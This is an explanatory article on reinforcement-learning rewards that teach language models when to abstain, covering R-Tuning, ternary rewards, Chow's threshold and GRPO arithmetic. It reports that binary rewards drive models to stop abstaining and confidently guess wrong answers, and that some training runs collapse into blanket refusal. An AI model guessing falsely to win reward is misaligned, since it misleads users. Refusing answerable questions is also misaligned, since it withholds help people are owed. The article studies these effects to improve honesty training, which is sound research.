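# Reinforcement learning rewards for abstention without fixed knowledge labels

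## From knowledge labels to rewards for outcomes

A language model writes by choosing one word fragment after another, according to probabilities learned from a large body of text. When asked for a fact that the text barely covers, it will usually still answer, in the same fluent tone as when it is correct. If the answer is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. One remedy is abstention, a response such as "I don't know" that declines to answer. But a model that abstains too readily also withholds answers it would have got right, so a developer has to teach it which questions to decline. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's responses, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. If an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a correct one, the model can learn when to abstain without anyone first sorting the questions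 into those it knows and those it doesn't.

A language model asked where Blaine Willenborg was born may give different answers on different tries, because it draws its words at random from learned probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct answer, Miami, on three tries out of ten and names some other city on the other seven. Its success probability, p, is the chance that it answers correctly, here 0.3. Training it to say "Miami" would fix that fact but leave thousands of equally shaky ones unchanged. Training it to say "I don't know" would give up a correct answer three times in ten. "Miami, but I'm only about 30% sure" would tell the user the most, but it requires a different kind of training and leaves the user to decide what to do with the number. The best choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is little in a pub quiz but could be serious for a drug dose.

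### Sorting the questions first

The label-first approach settles the matter before training starts. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, gave the recipe that later papers use as a baseline, and the Willenborg question comes from their examples. It runs as follows:

1. Put every training question to the model once and compare its answer with the reference answer.
2. If the two match, place the question in a "certain" set; otherwise place it in an "uncertain" set.
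3. Rewrite the training examples. The default keeps the reference answer and appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known."
4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten examples, so that it learns to reproduce them word by word.

R-Tuning-R is the variant that declines to answer. When asked about Willenborg, a conventionally fine-tuned model answered New York, while R-Tuning-R replied that it is not known. Zhang and colleagues still preferred the default because R-Tuning-R replaces reference answers that the model could have learned from.

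Which questions count as known depends on the sampling rule. In a further variant, R-Tuning-U, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times, measured how much the answers disagreed, and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement as uncertain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt R-Tuning as a baseline for their own method. They drew 256 responses per question and marked a question unknown only if none was correct. They then used "I don't know" as the target answer for the unknown questions.

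### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

At p = 0.3 these rules give different results. If the single try is a random draw, the Willenborg question lands in the certain set 30% of the time and in the uncertain set 70% of the time, so two questions with the same p can get opposite labels by chance. Under the 256-sample rule, the question almost certainly counts as known, because the chance of 256 failures in a row is less than 1 in 10^39. A question with p = 0.01 usually counts as known too, since it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 draws. The rule therefore gives the same label to questions the model rarely answers correctly and to those it reliably gets right, such as the capital of France.

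R-Tuning-U has a different problem because it measures agreement rather than correctness. When seven of ten answers are wrong, the model looks fairly consistent if all seven are New York and very uncertain if they are seven different cities, though the success probability is 0.3 either way. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times is rated perfectly certain. Because the rule always marks half the questions uncertain, a question's label also depends on how it ranks among the others in the dataset.

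A developer could fix the label's coarseness by storing the measured success rate instead of a yes or no, but the label would still go out of date. It describes the model at the moment of sampling, and training then changes the model. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to offline labels in *KARL*, and their results give an idea of how much a model can change. On held-out items from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.7% correctly before reinforcement learning and 56.3% after training that rewarded correctness alone. Labels from the start of such a run would become outdated, and every outdated "unknown" would train the model to withhold an answer it can now give. The 256-sample rule is probably less exposed to this than a single try, because its label is so coarse that it changes only when a question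 moves between practically no chance of success and some chance.

### Scoring what the model does now

Reinforcement learning uses rewards for outcomes instead of knowledge labels. In each round of training, the current model produces several responses to a question, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and the algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's parameters slightly. The updated model then produces the responses for the next round. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from its own current responses, whereas fine-tuning on relabelled data trains it to copy text prepared beforehand.

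Training updates the model according to each response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the average score of the responses sampled for a question as the baseline. If those responses all score the same, the model learns nothing from that question in that round. The objective in *TruthRL* also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before the training. This penalty discourages odd text that happens to score well. It also favors the model's starting habits, so a model that rarely abstained before training incurs some penalty for abstaining more often.

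Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1. If the model's probability p of answering the Willenborg question correctly is 0.3, an attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining scores higher. If the model improves until p = 0.8, an attempt earns 0.6 on average and answering scores higher. For a general penalty of λ points, the break-even is at p = λ/(1+λ). Nobody has to relabel the question as the model improves. Nobody has to compute p either, because about a fraction p of the sampled attempts will be correct, and their rewards push the model toward the option that scores higher on average.

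The method still needs reference answers. A grader can only give the right reward if it has "Miami" to compare the response with, and training at scale takes thousands of such question-and-answer pairs. What the developer can do without is the extra mark recording whether this particular model knows the answer. (R-Tuning-U also sorts its questions without consulting the answers, but then trains on them.)

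### Measures

Describing a model that sometimes declines to answer takes more than one measure. The answer rate, or coverage, is the share of questions it answers. Conditional accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The hallucination rate, as Wei and colleagues define it, is the share of all responses that are factually wrong, so correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations add up to 100%. The figures below are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model in *R-Tuning*, tested on simple factual questions from the ParaRel collection in the same subject areas as the training questions. The last two rows follow from the first two by multiplication.

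| Measure | R-Tuning-R | Conventional fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 44.0% | 100% |
| Conditional accuracy | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 5.7% | 33.5% |

R-Tuning-R gave up about 28 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid about 28 wrong ones, and its higher conditional accuracy does not reflect the lost correct answers. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the two models are almost level, with 32.6 points per hundred questions for R-Tuning-R and 33.1 for the other model. If a wrong answer loses two points, R-Tuning-R leads by 26.9 to −0.4. Any claim that one abstaining model beats another therefore assumes a penalty for errors, whether or not the paper states it.

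Calibration is a separate property that describes how well a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To compute the usual calibration error, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. If 60 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence are right, the gap is 0.3. A low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. A model that is right on 30% of all questions and attaches 30% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

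### Why a binary reward favours guessing

The simplest reward for factual questions is binary, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such a grader, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. An abstention always earns 0, but by their definition of a binary grader some response earns 1, so at least one candidate answer must have a nonzero chance of earning it. For the Willenborg question, an attempt earns 0.3 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even at p = 0.01, an attempt would earn more on average. Guessing and abstaining tie only when the model's answers have no chance of being correct.

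Kalai and colleagues made this argument mainly about tests. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit and the tenth gave partial credit, so a developer who tunes a model to rank higher on them trains it to guess. The same calculation applies when the grader's score is used as a training reward. Setting the reward to +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, as Wei and colleagues did in their binary comparison runs, doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because an abstention gets the same −1 as an error.

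The argument establishes which behaviour is rewarded more, but not how far training will shift the model towards it. Under a binary reward, wrong answers and abstentions score the same, so on a question that the model always gets wrong, every advantage is zero and the model is not pushed towards either answering or abstaining. If abstention disappears on those questions too, the tendency to answer has presumably generalised from questions where attempts sometimes succeed.

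Experiments suggest that training with a binary reward also stops models from abstaining on held-out questions. Gao and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and a binary reward on Natural Questions. Abstention on the held-out questions fell to 0.0% in both, from 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 32.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's hallucination rate fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because the training made it much more accurate. Qwen's rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, even though its correct answers also rose, from 23.0% to 37.0%. Its conditional accuracy, the share of attempted answers that were correct, improved slightly, from about 34% to 37%, so that measure alone would have hidden the extra wrong answers. A binary reward can therefore reduce errors in a model that rarely abstained to begin with, but Qwen had abstained on about a third of the questions, and after training it answered those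 too.

Two earlier studies found a similar loss on questions that have no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They rewarded only correct solutions and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. On 600 word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured abstention across 20 datasets and report an average drop of 24% in models tuned for step-by-step reasoning. That figure can't isolate the effect of the reward, because it compares finished reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. Their test of Tülu 3, a model series with public checkpoints from each training stage, comes closer to isolating it, and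 there the stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable answers lowered abstention. Both studies bear on Willenborg only indirectly, because noticing that a problem lacks a number, and so is unanswerable for everyone, is a different skill from recognising that one's own memory is poor.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides scoring: a proof that no computable model can avoid hallucinating on all inputs, and the tendency of human raters, whose judgements steer much of a chatbot's training, to prefer responses that agree with them. A better reward for factual questions would not change the raters' preferences. The impossibility result seems less serious if models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, though it would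 be useless for most purposes. There is also some evidence that models have the information they need to decide when to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain, which is consistent with the idea that training gave them no incentive to abstain.

Song and colleagues tried a fix that keeps the binary reward but replaces 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. On those problems alone, a refusal received 1 point and an answer received 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after correctness-only training, while its accuracy on the school-level problems of GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. This method brings back a label fixed before training, although the label marks whether a question is answerable rather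 than what the model knows. On every answerable problem, a refusal still received 0, the same as an error. The Willenborg question has an answer, so a model that gets it right three times in ten would still maximize its expected reward under this scheme by guessing.

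## How three rewards set a confidence threshold

A ternary reward gives correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers each a value of their own. Call the three values c, a and w. If the model attempts a question on which its success probability is p, it earns c with probability p and w with probability 1 − p, so an attempt is worth pc + (1 − p)w on average. An abstention is worth a, whatever p is. Answering therefore pays more when

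pc + (1 − p)w > a.

Subtracting w from both sides gives p(c − w) > a − w. As long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, c − w is positive, and dividing by it gives

p > (a − w)/(c − w).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. For rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, it equals λ/(1+λ), as given earlier. The threshold is zero for a binary reward, which treats an abstention the same as an error. If an abstention earns as much as a correct answer, the threshold is 1 and answering never earns more than abstaining.

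Adding 5 points to all three rewards changes nothing, because the threshold contains only differences between rewards and the 5 cancels. Doubling all three doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction. An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore behave the same under (1, 0, −1), (6, 5, 4) and (20, 0, −20), written in the order correct, abstain, wrong. Only the ratio (a − w)/(c − a) matters to it: what it loses by being wrong instead of abstaining, divided by what it gains by being right instead of abstaining. That ratio is λ, so any triple in which abstaining falls between the other two converts to the form (1, 0, −λ). (A training algorithm can be more sensitive than the ideal agent. If the rewards double and the KL penalty stays as it was, the penalty has half its former weight.)

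In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models on logic puzzles using six different penalties. The table gives the threshold for each penalty.

| Penalty λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering threshold | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Raising λ from 10 to 20 nearly halves the chance of error that the rule tolerates, from 9.1% to 4.8%. The penalty is also the number of correct answers needed to offset one error. At λ = 10 the threshold is 10/11, so out of eleven questions exactly at the threshold, the model would get ten right and one wrong. Those answers would add up to a reward of zero, the same as declining all eleven. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require 99% confidence.

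Some researchers fix the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, using abstention rewards of −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3. The next table converts these four settings, and two other reward triples, to confidence thresholds.

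| Correct, abstain, wrong | Equivalent λ | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1, −0.25, −1 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0.3, −1 | 1.86 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 0 | no finite value | 1 |

A model that gets Willenborg's birthplace right three times in ten should answer under the first triple and decline under all the others. An attempt earns −0.4 on average, as before, and abstaining under the first triple earns −0.5. These exam questions offer four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, which is exactly the first triple's threshold. Abstaining under that triple therefore never earns more on average than picking a letter at random, and neither model abstained at that setting.

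Extra terms in the reward can shift the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues deducted 0.5λ for malformed responses, including those longer than 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Suppose that at λ = 10, one attempted answer in ten was malformed and earned only this deduction, while abstentions were never malformed. The other attempts would then need to be right 96% of the time, instead of 91%, for answering to earn as much on average as abstaining.

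### Chow's reject rule

The rule is older than language models by decades. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. When the print had deteriorated, the machine could guess the character or reject it. Chow's paper of 1957, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, assigns one loss to a correct reading, a larger one to a rejection and the largest to a misreading. To minimise its expected loss, the machine should accept the most probable character only if its probability reaches

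(loss from misreading − loss from rejecting)/(loss from misreading − loss from reading correctly).

Treating each loss as a negative reward turns this into (a − w)/(c − w). Chow also proved that, among all rules that reject the same share of characters, the threshold rule makes the fewest errors. So a developer who has no penalty in mind but wants the model to answer, say, 70% of questions would still want a threshold.

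Later authors usually credit a second paper by Chow, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls λ/(1+λ) "Chow's threshold". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the version with costs, in which a classifier abstains whenever the expected cost of predicting exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1 and a rejection 0.25, the classifier should abstain when its chance of error is above 0.25, that is, when p is below 0.75. The triple (1, 0.5, −1) gives the same threshold, because subtracting 1 from each reward and halving the result gives 0, −0.25 and −1, which are the same costs written as negative rewards.

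The 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking which readings were wrong. This works because the characters that drop out as the threshold passes 0.9 each have a 10% chance of being misread, so counting them gives the number of errors removed. The calculation assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when these probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object, which worked better on remote-sensing images.

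A language model has at most an imperfect internal signal of how likely it is to be right, and Che and colleagues include this limit in their formulation of the problem. The best available policy is to answer when the average success probability of all questions that produce the same signal exceeds the threshold. If questions at p = 0.9 and p = 0.2 are equally common and produce the same signal, their average is 0.55, so the model does best by answering both kinds at λ = 1 and neither at λ = 2. A model that could tell them apart would answer the first kind and decline the second at either penalty.

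### An early ternary reward for question answering

Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, used three rewards before the current generation of language models. Their system answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, places and things joined by labelled links. To find the capital of France when the direct link is missing, it might go from France to its president and then to the city where he lives. Godin and colleagues added a link from every node to a "no answer" node. The system received a reward of 10 for reaching the correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for anything else, and it was trained without labels for which questions to decline.

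On a public graph of 14,505 entities, the system that always answered got 24.8% of the questions right. With the option to decline, it answered 58.5% of them and was right on 40.1% of those, or 23.5% of all questions. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from about 75 to 35, while correct answers fell by only 1.3. That is a very good result, but the rewards don't obviously explain it. They convert to λ = 0.01 and a threshold of about 1%, so an ideal agent would have declined only questions it had almost no chance of getting right. Many of the questions may have been that hard for this system. Godin and colleagues chose the rewards by trying various values and keeping those that gave the best combination of answer rate and conditional accuracy on validation questions, not by judging how bad an error is.

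Another of their experiments fits the ideal rule less well. When they cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.625 and left the others alone, the system answered almost nothing, even though the threshold had risen only to 14%. Under those rewards, a system that answered every question and got 24.8% right would have earned about 0.08 points per question, while one that declined nearly everything would have earned roughly zero, so training had produced the worse of the two. One plausible reason is that an untrained system moves through the graph more or less at random and is almost always wrong. Abstaining does earn more at that stage, and a system that has stopped answering gets few chances to improve.

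Godin and colleagues also report that a system learns to say "no answer" every time if doing so earns the same reward as a correct answer. They attribute this to the lack of any pattern that would let the system recognise unanswerable questions. But the threshold of 1 in the last row of the table above is enough to explain it, since no attempt can earn more than the full score guaranteed for abstaining.

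### How the answer rate depends on the questions

For example, a model might face three equal groups of questions, with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and be able to tell the groups apart perfectly. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer only the first two groups. It then gets 50% of all questions right and 16.7% wrong, and its mean reward is 0.33. The table compares these results with those for higher penalties and for a model that answers everything.

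| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups worth answering | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.9 | none |
| Ideal answer rate | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Mean reward, ideal answering | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Mean reward, answering everything | 0.13 | −0.30 | −3.77 |

Answering every question earns (1+λ) times the average p, minus λ. As Che and colleagues point out, this is negative whenever the average p is below the threshold. The average here is 0.57, so answering every question loses points once λ exceeds about 1.3. Selective answering still earns a positive score at λ = 2 because a third of the questions have a p well above the threshold.

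The ideal answer rate falls in steps as the penalty λ rises. The model should stop answering the hardest group once λ passes 0.25, the middle group at 1.5 and the easiest at 9. Raising λ from 2 to 8 would therefore leave its ideal behaviour unchanged, but raising it from 8 to 10 would make it abstain on every question. Real questions have success probabilities all along the scale, so the answer rate would fall along a curve whose shape depends on how those probabilities are spread. If every question in the example had p = 0.57, the average probability would be the same, but the model should answer everything at λ = 1 and nothing at λ = 2. An answer rate measured at one penalty therefore can't be assumed to hold for another model or set of questions, and a low rate doesn't by itself mean that the model is too cautious.

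The best behaviour can also score only slightly higher than the second-best. Answering a question earns (1+λ)(p − t) points more than abstaining, where t is the threshold. At λ = 10, an attempt at a question from the 0.9 group loses 0.1 points on average, and an attempt at one from the 0.2 group loses 7.8. The model will probably learn to abstain on the 0.2 group long before the 0.9 group, because an average loss of 0.1 may be hard to detect among individual rewards of 1 and −10. It could easily learn a somewhat inaccurate threshold without much effect on its score.

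### What the success probability refers to

The success probability depends on the question, the model's current state and how the model chooses its answer. The 0.3 for the Willenborg question assumes that the model samples its answer. If New York comes up five times in ten and the model always gives its most probable answer, p is zero because New York is wrong. Godin and colleagues sampled paths during training but used the most probable path in testing, so the success probabilities underlying the rewards differed slightly from those in testing.

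Reasoning complicates this further. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles, and the models worked through each puzzle before giving a solution or saying "I don't know". Two attempts at the same puzzle could go differently, so the decision to answer depends on the chance that the solution reached on this attempt is correct. When the researchers gave the λ = 1 model another try at puzzles it had abstained on, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions must therefore have come from one unsuccessful line of reasoning on a puzzle it could solve.

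Training also changes p, so p for a given question can rise above the threshold as the model improves. The model can benefit from this only if it still sometimes attempts such questions, because it can't learn from abstaining whether its answer would have been correct.

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly has learned only whether each p is above or below the threshold. At λ = 1 it answers both the 0.9 group and the 0.6 group, and its reward is the same whether or not it can tell them apart. It could add "I'm certain" to every answer without lowering its reward. A user who knows the penalty can conclude that each answer has a better than even chance of being right, but can't tell which answers are more likely to be right than others, so this reward doesn't by itself produce calibrated confidence. Training models at several penalties would narrow the possible range of p. If the models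 had the same underlying knowledge, a question that one answers at λ = 2 and another declines at λ = 10 would have a p between 0.67 and 0.91. A developer who wants a single model to state a probability can instead average the reward over many thresholds, so that differences anywhere along the scale affect the score.

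## How groups of sampled answers turn rewards into updates

An ideal agent answers whenever its success probability exceeds λ/(1+λ). Whether GRPO trains a language model to do the same depends on how GRPO compares the rewards within each group of sampled responses.

### One training step

Let G, the number of responses per question, be 8, and let the penalty λ be 1. For the Willenborg question, one step of GRPO might go like this:

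1. The current model produces eight responses. One says Miami, five name other cities and two say "I don't know".
2. The grader compares them with the reference answer and gives 1 point to Miami, −1 to each wrong city and 0 to each abstention.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The eight rewards add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5, and the differences are 1.5 for Miami, 0.5 for each abstention and −0.5 for each wrong city.
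4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference and comes to about 0.71 here. The resulting advantages are 2.12 for Miami, 0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong city.
5. It updates the model's parameters, with larger advantages producing larger adjustments.

Every word fragment in a response, including any reasoning before the final answer, gets the same advantage. In the version of GRPO that Wei and colleagues use, each response carries the same weight regardless of its length. The algorithm stops pushing a fragment's probability up or down once it has moved 20% in that direction since sampling. The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001.

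The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any push towards abstaining is matched by a push away from answering, and vice versa. In the example, the two abstentions have a combined advantage of 1.41, Miami has 2.12, and the five wrong cities have a combined advantage of -3.54. A single update therefore makes the model slightly more likely to say Miami or abstain, and less likely to name the wrong cities.

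### When an abstention gains

Suppose that k of the G responses attempt an answer and that j of those are correct. The rewards then add up to j − λ(k − j). An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's mean is negative, which happens when

j < λ(k − j), or equivalently j/k < λ/(1+λ).

The fraction j/k, the share of attempts that were correct, is a rough estimate of the current model's p, and the right-hand side is the answering threshold. The algorithm therefore pushes the model towards abstaining whenever this share is below the threshold, although the threshold is not an explicit part of the procedure. In the example, one attempt in six was correct, well below the required half. Dividing by the standard deviation can't reverse the direction of the push within a group, because the standard deviation is positive.

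This comparison replaces the knowledge label. With six attempts per group, p = 0.3 and λ = 1, an abstention gains in 74% of groups, breaks even in 19% and loses in 7%. If training raises p to 0.8, an abstention gains in 2%, breaks even in 8% and loses in 90%.

A single group can still push the model the wrong way, just as a single try can produce the wrong label in R-Tuning. At p = 0.3, 7% of groups have four or more correct answers out of six, and these groups push the model towards answering. Such errors have to average out over many updates. Wei and colleagues considered only one to three passes through their training questions, so the question about Willenborg's birthplace might come up only once. Most of the averaging must therefore happen across different questions about which the model is similarly unsure.

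The table gives the advantage of each abstention in several groups of eight, for λ = 1 (threshold 0.50) and λ = 4.5 (threshold 0.82).

| Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | +0.71 | +1.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.30 | +0.27 |
| 0 | 7 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

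In the second row, two thirds of the attempts are correct, which is enough at λ = 1 but too few at λ = 4.5, so the sign changes. In the last four rows, the penalty makes no difference.

### Groups in which the penalty cancels

With seven wrong answers and one abstention, the mean reward is −7λ/8. The abstention's reward is 7λ/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is √7 × λ/8. Dividing the first by the second cancels λ and leaves √7, or about 2.65, so a penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of 100 would produce the same update. Changing the reward for abstaining also has no effect, as long as it stays above the reward for an error.

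The same thing happens in every group with only two different rewards. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so the advantages depend only on how many responses get each reward. In a group of six correct answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of −1.73 for any λ. The penalty therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes.

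Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the overall scale of the rewards, so doubling all three has no effect on the update. In algorithms that skip the division, doubling them weakens the KL penalty relative to the rewards.

To see which kinds of groups occur in practice, Gao and colleagues sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, those containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. So at the start of training, much of the pressure on abstention came from groups that always reinforce it, whatever the value of λ. Gao and colleagues attribute runs that end in blanket refusal to this imbalance.

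A group of eight abstentions gives no signal because all its rewards are equal. Che and colleagues calculate that if the model attempts a question once in a thousand samples, 99.2% of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions. Even with groups of 256, the figure is 77.4%.

A group of eight wrong answers is equally uninformative. The ternary reward scores abstentions above wrong answers, but this can only affect training if the model abstains at least occasionally. Gao and colleagues trained one model with a binary reward until it had stopped abstaining, then switched to a reward that favoured abstention on questions it couldn't answer. The model never abstained again, because its samples contained no abstentions to reinforce. Wei and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain, which probably helps some abstentions appear early on.

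Under a binary reward, groups that mix only wrong answers and abstentions also give no signal. In Wei and colleagues' example of a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1 under the ternary reward.

If a group contains a correct answer, a binary reward makes abstentions less likely, just as it does errors. In the Willenborg group, it would give Miami an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other seven responses −0.38. The KL penalty or side effects of other updates can still make abstaining more likely on some questions, but the binary reward itself never reinforces it.

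### TruthRL's training curves

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with retrieved web pages, and recorded how often the model abstained during training. Abstention soon fell to almost nothing with the binary reward but stayed well above zero with the ternary reward. The final model trained with the ternary reward declined to answer 24% of the CRAG test questions.

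Wei and colleagues also plotted two kinds of groups separately for the ternary reward. The share of abstentions rose throughout training in groups made up only of wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups with abstentions and at least one correct answer. They call the second kind "anti-abstention groups" and say that abstention is penalised in them.

That description is too broad. The Willenborg group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions belongs to the second kind, yet each abstention in it has an advantage of 0.71. At λ = 1, an abstention's advantage is negative only if the correct answers outnumber the wrong ones. Because the advantage depends on the group's mean, a single correct answer guarantees only that the abstentions score below that answer.

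The distinction has practical consequences. At p = 0.3, six attempts include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. If the reward really penalised abstention in all those groups, it would usually push the model to answer a question that it gets wrong seven times in ten. (KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, adopts this stricter rule on purpose.)

The falling curve is consistent with the arithmetic, even though it combines groups that favour abstention with groups that discourage it. If most of these groups contain more correct answers than wrong ones, the updates discourage abstention on average. Rising accuracy could also lower the curve even if the updates didn't discourage abstention, because more correct answers in a group of fixed size leave less room for abstentions. The plot can't separate these explanations, and splitting the groups by whether correct answers outnumber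 wrong ones would have been a better test.

### How rare answers erase the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages within a group but not their signs. But it scales different groups by different amounts, so it can change which behaviour training favours on average. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this scaling replaces whatever penalty the designer chose with a penalty of 1.

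Their argument starts with a question that the model nearly always declines. If the chance of an attempt is far below 1/G, most groups contain only abstentions and provide no learning signal. Almost all the others contain exactly one attempt. With G = 8 and a 1% chance of an attempt, 92.3% of groups contain no attempt, 7.5% contain one and 0.3% contain more.

So nearly all the learning comes from groups of seven abstentions and one answer, which have only two different rewards. A correct answer gets an advantage of √7, and a wrong one gets −√7, whether λ is 1 or 20. For a question with success probability p, the average advantage of an attempt in these groups is

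p√7 − (1 − p)√7 = (2p − 1)√7.

This is positive whenever p is above one half. For groups of size G, √(G − 1) replaces √7, and the break-even point stays the same. The effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5.

At λ = 4.5, the designer wants the model to answer only if it has at least an 82% chance of being right. For a question with p = 0.7, an attempt earns 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65 points on average, so the model should decline. But the average advantage of a rare attempt is 0.4 × 2.65, or about 1.06, so training pushes the model towards answering. The same happens for every question with p between 0.50 and 0.82. At λ = 0.5, where the intended threshold is one third, training instead discourages a rare attempt at a question with p = 0.4, even though the attempt earns points on average.

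The push towards answering weakens as attempts become more common. When the answer probability is well above 1/G but still low, each group contains enough attempts for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the updates without moving the threshold. For a question with p between 0.50 and 0.82, training therefore makes attempts less likely when they are frequent and more likely when they are rare, and the answer rate settles in between. Che and colleagues show that this settled rate is roughly proportional to 1/G, so group size, which most people would choose based on cost, determines how often the model answers such questions.

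In small groups, the answer rate can settle well above what the intended rule would produce. With groups of eight and λ = 4.5, weighting every possible group by its probability gives a resting answer rate of about 21% for a question with p = 0.6 and about 72% for one with p = 0.7, though the intended rule would have the model decline both every time. The reason is visible in groups with two attempts and six abstentions. At p = 0.7, both attempts are correct 49% of the time, and their advantages add up to 3.46. In the 42% of cases with one right and one wrong, the sum is only −1.67, even though the penalty for the error is 4.5 times the reward for the correct answer. The large penalty increases the group's standard deviation, which reduces the penalty's own effect on the update. These figures assume that the model can adjust its behaviour on each question independently, which a real language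 model can't do.

### The test of the effective penalty

Che and colleagues first checked the result by enumerating the possible groups for λ = 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. In each case, the average push towards answering matched the formula to three decimal places.

The researchers then ran a test with data from a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They left the model unchanged and trained only a small "head", a function with four adjustable numbers that decides whether to answer or abstain. The head's input was the model's preference between a symbol for answering and a symbol for refusing. The rewards came from trivia answers that the researchers had generated and graded beforehand. They tested answer rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, groups of 64 and 256, and penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

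When answers were rare, the update to the head was the same for all three penalties in every setting tested. This behaviour should begin at an answer rate near 1/G, where G is the group size. Raising G from 64 to 256 should therefore lower that rate by a factor of about 4, and it fell by a factor of 3.79.

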